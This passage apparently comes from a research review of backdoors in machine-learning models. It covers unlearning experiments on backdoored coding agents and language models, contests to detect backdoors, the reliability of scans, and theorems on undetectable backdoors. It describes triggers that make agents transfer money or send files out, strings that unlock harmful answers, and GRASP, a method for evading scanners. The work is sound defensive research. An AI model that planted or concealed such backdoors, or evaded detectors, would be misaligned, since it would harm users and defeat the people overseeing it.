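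The experiments also lack a comparison with the same amount of clean fine-tuning. Clean training alone greatly weakened Zhan and colleagues' plain coding-agent backdoors, so some of the 56 erasures might have happened without a second backdoor. Durability also depended on the text the attacker used. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived with an ASR of 54% to 77% and planted them again using examples written by a different language model. Like the originals, the new versions began with an ASR of 100%, but planting a second backdoor erased four of the five.

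The defender's backdoor is supposed to be harmless, but in the experiments its actions came from the same list as the attacker's. For example, one of the defender's backdoors sent a file to an outsider. A harmless response might interfere less with a harmful one, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Rerouting

In rerouting, the old trigger still has an effect but no longer causes its original action. Suppose the attacker's backdoor deletes a directory when a request is in Arabic, and the defender's backdoor creates a calendar entry when a request is in French. In both cases, the model first writes "Language trigger detected!" After the defender's training, an Arabic request may still produce that phrase, but the phrase now leads to the calendar entry.

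In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the new action took over, meaning that the old trigger produced it at least half the time. In the other 11, the model still recognised the old trigger but took the new action less often or not at all. Takeover was more common when both triggers were of the same type (6 of 10 cases) than when they differed (2 of 9). A few cases in the erased group were also hidden reroutes, in which the recognition phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still caused the new action.

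The original action never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. The researchers had given all triggers of a type the same recognition phrase, and they suggest that this shared phrase lets the new action replace the old one. A real attacker's backdoor would have no phrase in common with the defender's, so planting one backdoor of every common type may not work as a defense outside the experiment.

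### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. When the researchers planted two to four together, adding a defensive backdoor erased 28 of the 78 originals they checked (36%), compared with 56% of backdoors planted alone. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partial cases. Unlearning the defensive backdoor then brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

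The researchers also report that unlearning one original backdoor cleared another in the same model in 52 of 60 cases, but this test assumes that the defender has already discovered one of the attacker's triggers. The cases come from nine models with 27 backdoors in total, where the researchers unlearned each backdoor in turn and measured the others. Unlearning cleared the other backdoor in 4 of 6 cases in models with two backdoors, all 18 in models with three, and 30 of 36 in models with four.

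The failures were concentrated in particular backdoors. Unlearning the one triggered by a range of network addresses helped least against the others, and one model still sent money every time French triggered its backdoor. A defender who has found one trigger, perhaps with a scanner, therefore has good reason to unlearn it but can't assume that no other backdoors remain.

### Why unlearning spreads from one backdoor to another

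Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, examined this spread more systematically in six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

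To unlearn one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on web text for 20 updates. In about 200 examples (1%), they inserted the backdoor's trigger and left the text after it unchanged. Backdoors kept working in a control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers, so the effects on other backdoors came from the unlearning rather than from forgetting during ordinary training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They still worked on nearly every triggered input after any of the other types was unlearned, although unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Planting and then unlearning a backdoor that changes the language would therefore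 be a poor defense against one that outputs a fixed sentence.

The researchers explain the differences by comparing what each unlearning run changes inside the model. For every component $\ell$, they measured the average change in activations, $\bar d^{(\ell)}$, on inputs with the trigger of backdoor $b$. They did this once after unlearning $b$ itself and once after unlearning another backdoor $b'$, then added up the differences:

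$$D(b',b)=\sum_\ell\big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\big|.$$

Suppose that unlearning French changes three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on inputs with the French trigger. If unlearning German changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same inputs, the differences add up to a distance of 0.2. If unlearning Bob changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the distance from French is 0.8. Smaller distances went with a lower remaining ASR, with an average rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The ASR often stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply.

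The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes many measurements from each training run, and both numbers tend to fall during a run. The measure also ignores the direction of a change, so two runs that push a component in opposite directions can have a distance of zero. A defender couldn't calculate the measure for an unknown backdoor, since it requires triggered inputs.

In most of the models, Bouger and colleagues planted all the backdoors in a single short training run, whereas a real defender would add one much later than the attacker. Two models called Gaperon come closer to that situation because their French and German backdoors date from pre-training. In the larger one, unlearning the later lower-case backdoor also weakened the two older ones. It is less clear whether unlearning spreads between dissimilar triggers. When a row of ten owl emojis replaced the words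 that triggered positive text, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, though unlearning the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

### Recognition that outlasts the action

A low ASR after any of these treatments may mean that the model still recognises the trigger but no longer acts on it. The agents that learned to decline the planted action stopped taking it but still recognised the second trigger 100% of the time. They were trained to do this, so the result isn't surprising, but it shows that a model can recognise a trigger perfectly with an ASR of zero. The 19 rerouted cases are more worrying because recognition survived even though nobody trained for it.

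The researchers also examined one agent with a tool that estimates which next words each layer's activity makes more likely. The attacker's backdoor had made the agent transfer money for users whose network addresses fell in a certain range. After the defender planted a second backdoor and trained the agent to unlearn it, the agent behaved normally for those users, but words connected with the old trigger were still among the ten most favoured in some intermediate layers.

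This is weak evidence that the agent still detected the trigger. Before the treatment, similar words were also prominent when the address was harmless, so they don't reliably indicate that the trigger is present. The researchers also calibrated the tool on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and unlearning data, which may make such words more likely to appear. The finding suggests that part of the backdoor mechanism remained, but doesn't show that it could still cause the transfer.

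### Reactivation by a few poisoned examples

Min and colleagues used a more direct test, in which they retrained a cleaned image classifier on a few triggered examples. Zhu and colleagues used the same test to compare several cleaning methods on ten kinds of backdoor. The table gives their averages.

| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy | ASR after cleaning | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
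| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | not tested |
| BTI-DBF, reconstructs the trigger | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP, prunes neurons | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU, adversarial training | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM, Min and colleagues' own method | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Training on the real trigger with correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU looked like one of the better methods until retraining raised the attack success rate (ASR) of one simple patch backdoor from 3.0% to 96.9%. BI-BAU did nearly as well as a defender who knows the trigger. It did worse on a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, where retraining raised the ASR of the same type of backdoor from 3.3% to 55.0%.

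Even after a defender had trained the network on the real trigger, retraining brought the reflection backdoor from 2.6% to 70.8%, compared with 11.6% after BI-BAU. A defender who knows the trigger seems unlikely to leave more of the backdoor behind than one who doesn't. BI-BAU may instead make a network slower to learn that kind of trigger, even from scratch. The resistance to retraining could then come from this slower learning rather than from the absence of the old backdoor.

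Zhu and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a cleaned network's internal activity resembles that of the backdoored network. For a backdoor triggered by warping the whole image, the score was 0.1765 after cleaning with SAU and 0.1764 with BI-BAU, which suggests that both methods left equally little of the backdoor. But retraining brought the backdoor back to 96.1% after SAU and only 12.8% after BI-BAU. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a backdoor is hard to revive.

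### Triggers that outlast concept erasure

The defender of an image generator may know the unwanted output but not the trigger. Developers use concept erasure to stop a generator from producing, for example, pictures of a particular person. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if an attacker has already tied a trigger to that person. Erasure methods mostly target the link between the person's name and the picture, but the trigger is linked to the picture separately.

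The experiments covered six erasure methods, three of which search for other prompts that might bring the concept back. After erasure, the trigger still produced the erased celebrity in up to 82.5% of images and the erased object in up to 94.4%. For objects, the strongest version of the attack averaged 71.6%. An attacker who could only add poisoned pictures to the training data, at a rate of 1%, still reached up to 80.2% for celebrities and up to 92.7% for objects.

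Some erasure methods were better at removing backdoors that changed only the text-processing part of the generator, or the layers that connect text to image, than one spread through the image-generating network. A developer who tests only the erased name, or paraphrases of it, would conclude that the generator can no longer draw the person. Braun and colleagues suggest using such backdoors to test new erasure methods.

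### Distinguishing removal from suppression

Zhu and colleagues define complete unlearning as a match between the cleaned network $f_u$ and a network $f_c$ that never had the backdoor, on clean inputs $X_c$ and triggered inputs $X_b$:

$$f_u(X_c)=f_c(X_c), \qquad f_u(X_b)=f_c(X_b).$$

The definition concerns only outputs, so a network that suppresses its backdoor perfectly would satisfy it. A test for removal therefore has to include further training, as Min and colleagues' test does. The comparison with a model that never had the backdoor is fairest if the tester first cleans both models with the same method, because cleaning may slow the learning of any new backdoor. If the once-backdoored model then relearned the behaviour from 10 triggered examples and the other needed 100, some of the backdoor must have remained. If both needed about 100, the cleaning had probably removed it.

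The tester should also retrain the once-backdoored model on ordinary data without the trigger, because later users will do the same. In the Llama replication, that kind of training brought back a backdoor that training on pirate-style answers had suppressed.

Neither of the two studies of unlearning in language models included such retraining, so their low attack success rates are good evidence that the behaviour stopped but little evidence about whether it could return. The test also requires the trigger, so researchers can run it only on test models with planted backdoors. It can show that a method tends to remove backdoors of a certain kind, but not that it has removed an unknown backdoor from a particular model.

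### Costs in ordinary performance

BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about six percentage points on average, and by more when the attacker anticipated the defense. Zhu and colleagues built two backdoors designed to share features with the target class. BI-BAU still kept their attack success rates below 10% after retraining, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%, a loss few developers would accept to remove a backdoor they only suspect.

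Planting and unlearning a backdoor reduced performance less in the agent experiments. The original Qwen3-8B completed between 50% and 69% of its tasks, depending on the task type, and agents stayed in roughly the same range after the researchers unlearned their second backdoor. With the method that does not use the trigger, performance changed by about four points.

Bouger and colleagues' models lost more accuracy, nearly all of it from the extra training on web text rather than from the unlearning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% originally and 70.0% after the backdoors were planted. After unlearning, it scored between 69.5% and 69.8%, against 69.9% for the control. Llama-3.1-8B lost only about one point from the extra training. The paper's text puts all the models within half a point of their originals, but its tables contradict this. A defender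 who plants a backdoor in order to remove it also has to do the extra training, so the resulting loss of accuracy should be counted as an effect of the method.

The planting step can also severely damage an agent's ordinary performance. In the agent study's tests of different learning rates for seven backdoors, two of the resulting agents completed 0% and 4% of their ordinary tasks at the default rate. At a third of that rate, they completed 62% and 77%, and both backdoors still worked. A defender would notice the drop on an ordinary benchmark and could start again from the original model with a lower rate.

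## How far a clean result can be trusted

If a scan finds nothing, the model may be sound or the scanner may have missed a defect. Researchers hold contests to measure how often scanners miss defects. The organisers plant backdoors in some models, and the entrants try to find them without knowing the triggers.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the largest of these contests, TrojAI, in 2020. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, dated January 2026, the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. Most were image classifiers or models for text tasks, but others were malware detectors, reinforcement learning agents, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

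In each round, the organisers published some labelled models for entrants to build detectors with and kept the rest secret. Entrants submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on the secret models without a network connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand. NIST also held back a second secret set, in case entrants tuned their detectors to the first one through repeated submissions. The organisers checked one round for such tuning and found no sign of it, although detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones.

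The main score was ROC-AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). The best detector scored 0.93 in the harder of two rounds on object detection. In the first round on language models, four teams scored 1.00, including one that used BAIT, the method that searches for the target text. After the organisers revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without any tuning.

The test set for that round contained only 12 models. If half were backdoored, random scores would rank every backdoored model above every clean one about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But zero false alarms on six clean models is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

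The backdoors in that round were also unusually reliable, because the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the programme's evaluators later ran the four perfect detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and at worst were no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made much less difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The backdoors in both tests were weak from the start, so neither test shows directly what happens when clean fine-tuning weakens a strong one. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes a borrowed model before scanning it may weaken a backdoor into the range where the best detectors became unreliable.

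Detectors often transferred poorly between rounds. One team's detector did well on the third set of image classifiers but badly on the second and fourth. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, many detectors could handle new network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes and the kind of trigger. Someone scanning a model they didn't train usually doesn't know any of these details.

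The organisers concluded that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, and that weight statistics worked best on small models. They consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs and the newer triggers are too subtle. They also say defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. In December 2024, the leading entry in the contest on repairing language models left an average attack success rate of 66%, compared with 76% for NIST's own example program. Another entry reduced the rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on the MMLU knowledge test, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

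### Contests on finding the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and 2023. The first edition used image classifiers, and its detection track attracted at most 18 teams, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which describes a later contest by the European Space Agency. For the second edition, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model. Entrants received the model and the target texts, and had to find the trigger that produced each text.

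*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), written by an entrant, gives two scores for this task. One is the share of attempts in which the proposed triggers produced the target text, and the best run reached 98.7%. The other, recall, measures how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones. The same run's recall was 0.167, hardly better than the 0.14 for random sentences of the right general kind, and three standard search methods scored below 0.14.

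The entrants could therefore make the model produce almost any target text, but they rarely found the phrase the organisers had planted. Many inputs can lead a large language model to the same output, so a search may find one that was not planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), also by entrants, questions whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the target texts alone. It also suggests that the organisers may have made the task easier than it could have been.

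*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the SaTML conference that used several language models trained to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who tampers with the safety-training data can plant a string that unlocks harmful answers when added to any prompt, and entrants had to find these strings. In both this contest and the 2023 challenge, entrants knew that a backdoor existed and what it did. The contests therefore tested how well entrants could find a trigger, but not whether they could tell if a model had a backdoor at all, which a developer has to decide first.

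Even a successful search may reconstruct a trigger that most people can't recognise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also describes another contest at SaTML in 2024, which used one image network with 16 backdoors. A hundred people looked at the reconstructed triggers and chose what each showed from eight options. In the second-best entry's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised wood grain, which is worse than guessing.

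### Why contest results may not carry over

Contest organisers don't change their backdoors after planting them, but a real attacker can run a published scanner on a backdoored model and keep changing the model until it passes. One of the TrojAI teams demonstrated the danger with an attack called GRASP, which alters how sharply the model's output changes near the trigger. Gradient-based searches depend on that change, and GRASP evaded them without making the backdoor less effective.

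The language models in TrojAI were also easier to examine than some models a developer might encounter. The organisers couldn't afford to train them from scratch, so they fine-tuned public models. They report that a common source model makes detection significantly easier, because a detector can look for odd changes from the original. If a backdoor was inserted during pre-training, there is no clean original to compare against.

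Contest scores are even weaker evidence about defects that nobody planted. In TrojAI, detectors often flagged clean models because of natural backdoors, and each such flag counted as a false alarm. Entrants could therefore improve their scores by making their detectors ignore these weaknesses, though a developer would want to know about them.

### What a flag and a clean scan are worth

About half the models in TrojAI were backdoored. The share among models that developers download is unknown but presumably much smaller, which greatly changes what a scan result means.

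Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

The scanner passes the other 98,911 models, and 10 of these have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. In general, if $p$ is the probability before the scan, $s$ the share of backdoored models the scanner catches and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

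$$\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

The same scanner gives very different assurance depending on where the model came from:

| Probability before the scan | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 9.2% |

A clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor about tenfold in every row. For a model from a well-known developer, most of the confidence comes from the low starting probability rather than the scan. For a file from an already distrusted anonymous account, a remaining risk of 1% or 9% may be too high.

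The tenfold reduction depends on the scanner catching 90% of the backdoors that real attackers plant. If it catches only 20% of them, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,240, which hardly justifies running the scan.

A second scanner helps much less if some backdoors are designed to evade both. If two scanners each catch 90% of backdoors and their misses are independent, two clean results bring the probability of a backdoor down to about 1 in 98,000. If half of all attackers have designed their backdoors to evade both scanners, one clean result leaves a probability of about 1 in 1,800, and a second lowers it only to about 1 in 1,900. The two scanners should therefore work on different principles, which makes it harder to evade both. TrojAI's evaluators found that combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from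 a single team.

A scanner's flags are also hard to trust when backdoors are rare. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the scanner's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the models it flags to have one. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to scan about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. The language-model rounds of TrojAI used 194 models in total, including backdoored ones. No published contest on language models comes close to showing that a scanner is precise enough for routine screening at that base rate.

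### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners would improve these figures, but they have mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The bank can run any test on the classifier that finishes in a realistic time.

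A backdoor is undetectable with query access if no such test can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the honest one differ. Undetectability with the weights is much stronger. The tester receives a complete description of the network and still can't tell, noticeably better than by guessing, whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove three results:

| What the tester has | Classifiers covered | Assumption |
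|---|---|---|
| answers to chosen inputs | any classifier | secure digital signatures exist |
| weights and training data | those trained by the random Fourier features method | certain lattice problems are hard |
| weights and training data | networks with one hidden layer and random features | finding a hidden cluster in a random network of links is hard |

The first result relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. If a classifier misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and the result assumes that forgery is infeasible. It also follows that the classifier is as accurate on ordinary inputs as the same classifier without the vulnerability, and that someone who has seen several triggered inputs still can't make a new one. The theorem doesn't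 cover testers who read the weights, since they could notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

The other two results concern methods that begin with a layer of random numbers and train only what comes after it. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and follows the algorithm exactly, but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern and look random to anyone without the key. A test that could detect the backdoored network would also detect the pattern, and so solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Checks for statistical anomalies, such as the spectral method for finding poisoned examples, must therefore fail on these networks too.

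Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. They leave open how well the other two backdoors survive it. Therefore, none of the paper's backdoors is proven both to be undetectable from the weights and to survive fine-tuning.

The results also limit what tests for adversarial examples can show. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, a small change to any input could fool the backdoored version, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust original.

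These theorems rule out a scanner guaranteed to work on every network, since it would have to work on the networks they cover. But the two that apply even when the tester has the weights cover only simple networks with random features, not deep networks in which every layer is trained. Nobody has shown that the backdoors in the experiments on language models are undetectable in this sense, and scanners find many of them, which is a fair reason to keep scanning. The query result covers any classifier, which matters to customers who can reach a model only through an online service.

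### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a model before release, the defender looks at one particular input while the model is running and decides whether it is a trigger. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ that answers yes or no.
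2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If each function returns yes on exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an honest function that returns yes on the trigger and a backdoored one that returns yes on a different input. In both cases, the defender would almost certainly see a function with a single yes and an input on which it returns no, and so could not tell the cases apart.

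Whether the defender can win depends on the set of functions from which the attacker chooses.

| Functions | Can the defender win? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| any set, unlimited computing time | yes, almost always | $\varepsilon$ is far below 1 divided by the set's VC dimension |
| any set that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | yes, efficiently | $\varepsilon$ is small enough |
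| decision trees of moderate size | yes, about as fast as running the tree once | all inputs are equally likely and $\varepsilon$ is small enough |
| all logical circuits of moderate size | no, not efficiently | one-way functions and strong program obfuscation exist |

The VC dimension of a set of functions measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the answer on one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's answers and uses a known learning method to predict its answer on the input being checked. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input whose answer was changed. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with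 many fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. By the bound in the proof, the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time.

If the backdoor changed one input in 10,000, the samples would have to be 100 times smaller to avoid the changed inputs, and the guarantee would disappear. This limit comes from the problem rather than the method. When the functions can produce every pattern of answers on 1,000 equally likely inputs, an attacker can reverse one answer and the result looks as plausible as the original.

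The second result follows from the same argument with a faster learning method. For decision trees, the defence needs no learning. A tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer, and a random input has about a one in a billion chance of reaching a particular answer 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep. A backdoor that changes very few inputs has to involve such a deep answer, so the defender can count the questions. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reaches its answer.

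The negative result uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell it from any other obfuscated program with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key, then reverses the answer at the trigger. Without the key, the defender can't know what that answer should have been, and the obfuscation hides the change. No efficient defence can therefore work for all logical circuits, which can express almost any practical computation, including neural networks.

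Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this construction, but they consider it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people find them so hard to interpret. They point out that a defender with access to the whole training process might succeed where one with only the finished model fails. In their construction, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger.

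The positive results can't simply be applied to unplanted defects. Christiano and colleagues are interested in models that learn on their own to cooperate during training and behave differently elsewhere. In that case the trigger depends on the network and its training data, rather than being drawn at random. A defence that retrains a similar model might then reproduce the defect, because similar training caused it. Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better but have few examples of them.

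### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove one using only the model's answers. This requires the true labels to have a suitable structure, but it works regardless of what the attacker has done to the model.

For example, suppose the right answer is three times the input, with all arithmetic done modulo 101. The right answer for 7 is 21, but a backdoor makes the model answer 50. The defender picks a random number, such as 40, and asks about 40 and 47 instead. The model answers 19 and 40, the remainders of 120 and 141 after division by 101. The difference is 21, the right answer for 7. Each question is random on its own, so it hits the backdoor only about 1% of the time. The defender can repeat this with other random numbers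 and take the most common result, without learning whether 7 was a trigger.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 results let a defender efficiently correct single answers when the true labels are nearly linear or nearly polynomial. For another mathematically structured class, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Nobody has shown that correct answers to coding requests have this kind of structure, so these results don't yet offer a defence for language models.

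Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a more general defence, which adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. The noise can mask the small change that activates the backdoor. But the defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows what noise is used can choose a larger change or a different kind. Enough noise to stop every backdoor might also make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

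### What only control of data and weights can show

Testing can show only how a model behaves on the inputs tested and how well a scanner finds known kinds of backdoor. To establish that nobody has planted a backdoor, a developer needs evidence of how the model was made.

In principle, the hired trainer could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs and note that they would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because those are all the trainer tampers with in their strongest results. The customer could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together, in which case only one of them would need to be honest. The proofs currently take considerably more computation than the training. They also suit only a customer who knows exactly how to train the model but lacks the computers,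 because a company that hires a trainer for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check.

Proof that the training followed the algorithm doesn't help if the training data was poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models it uses. Employees can also tamper with a model. The report mentions a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. It recommends combining careful data sourcing and records of each model's origin with tests before deployment, input filters, and monitoring of the running model.

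A developer who has trusted original weights can rule out later tampering, which no test of behaviour can do. But those weights can still contain natural triggers, under-trained tokens and other failures that nobody planted, and finding them requires testing.
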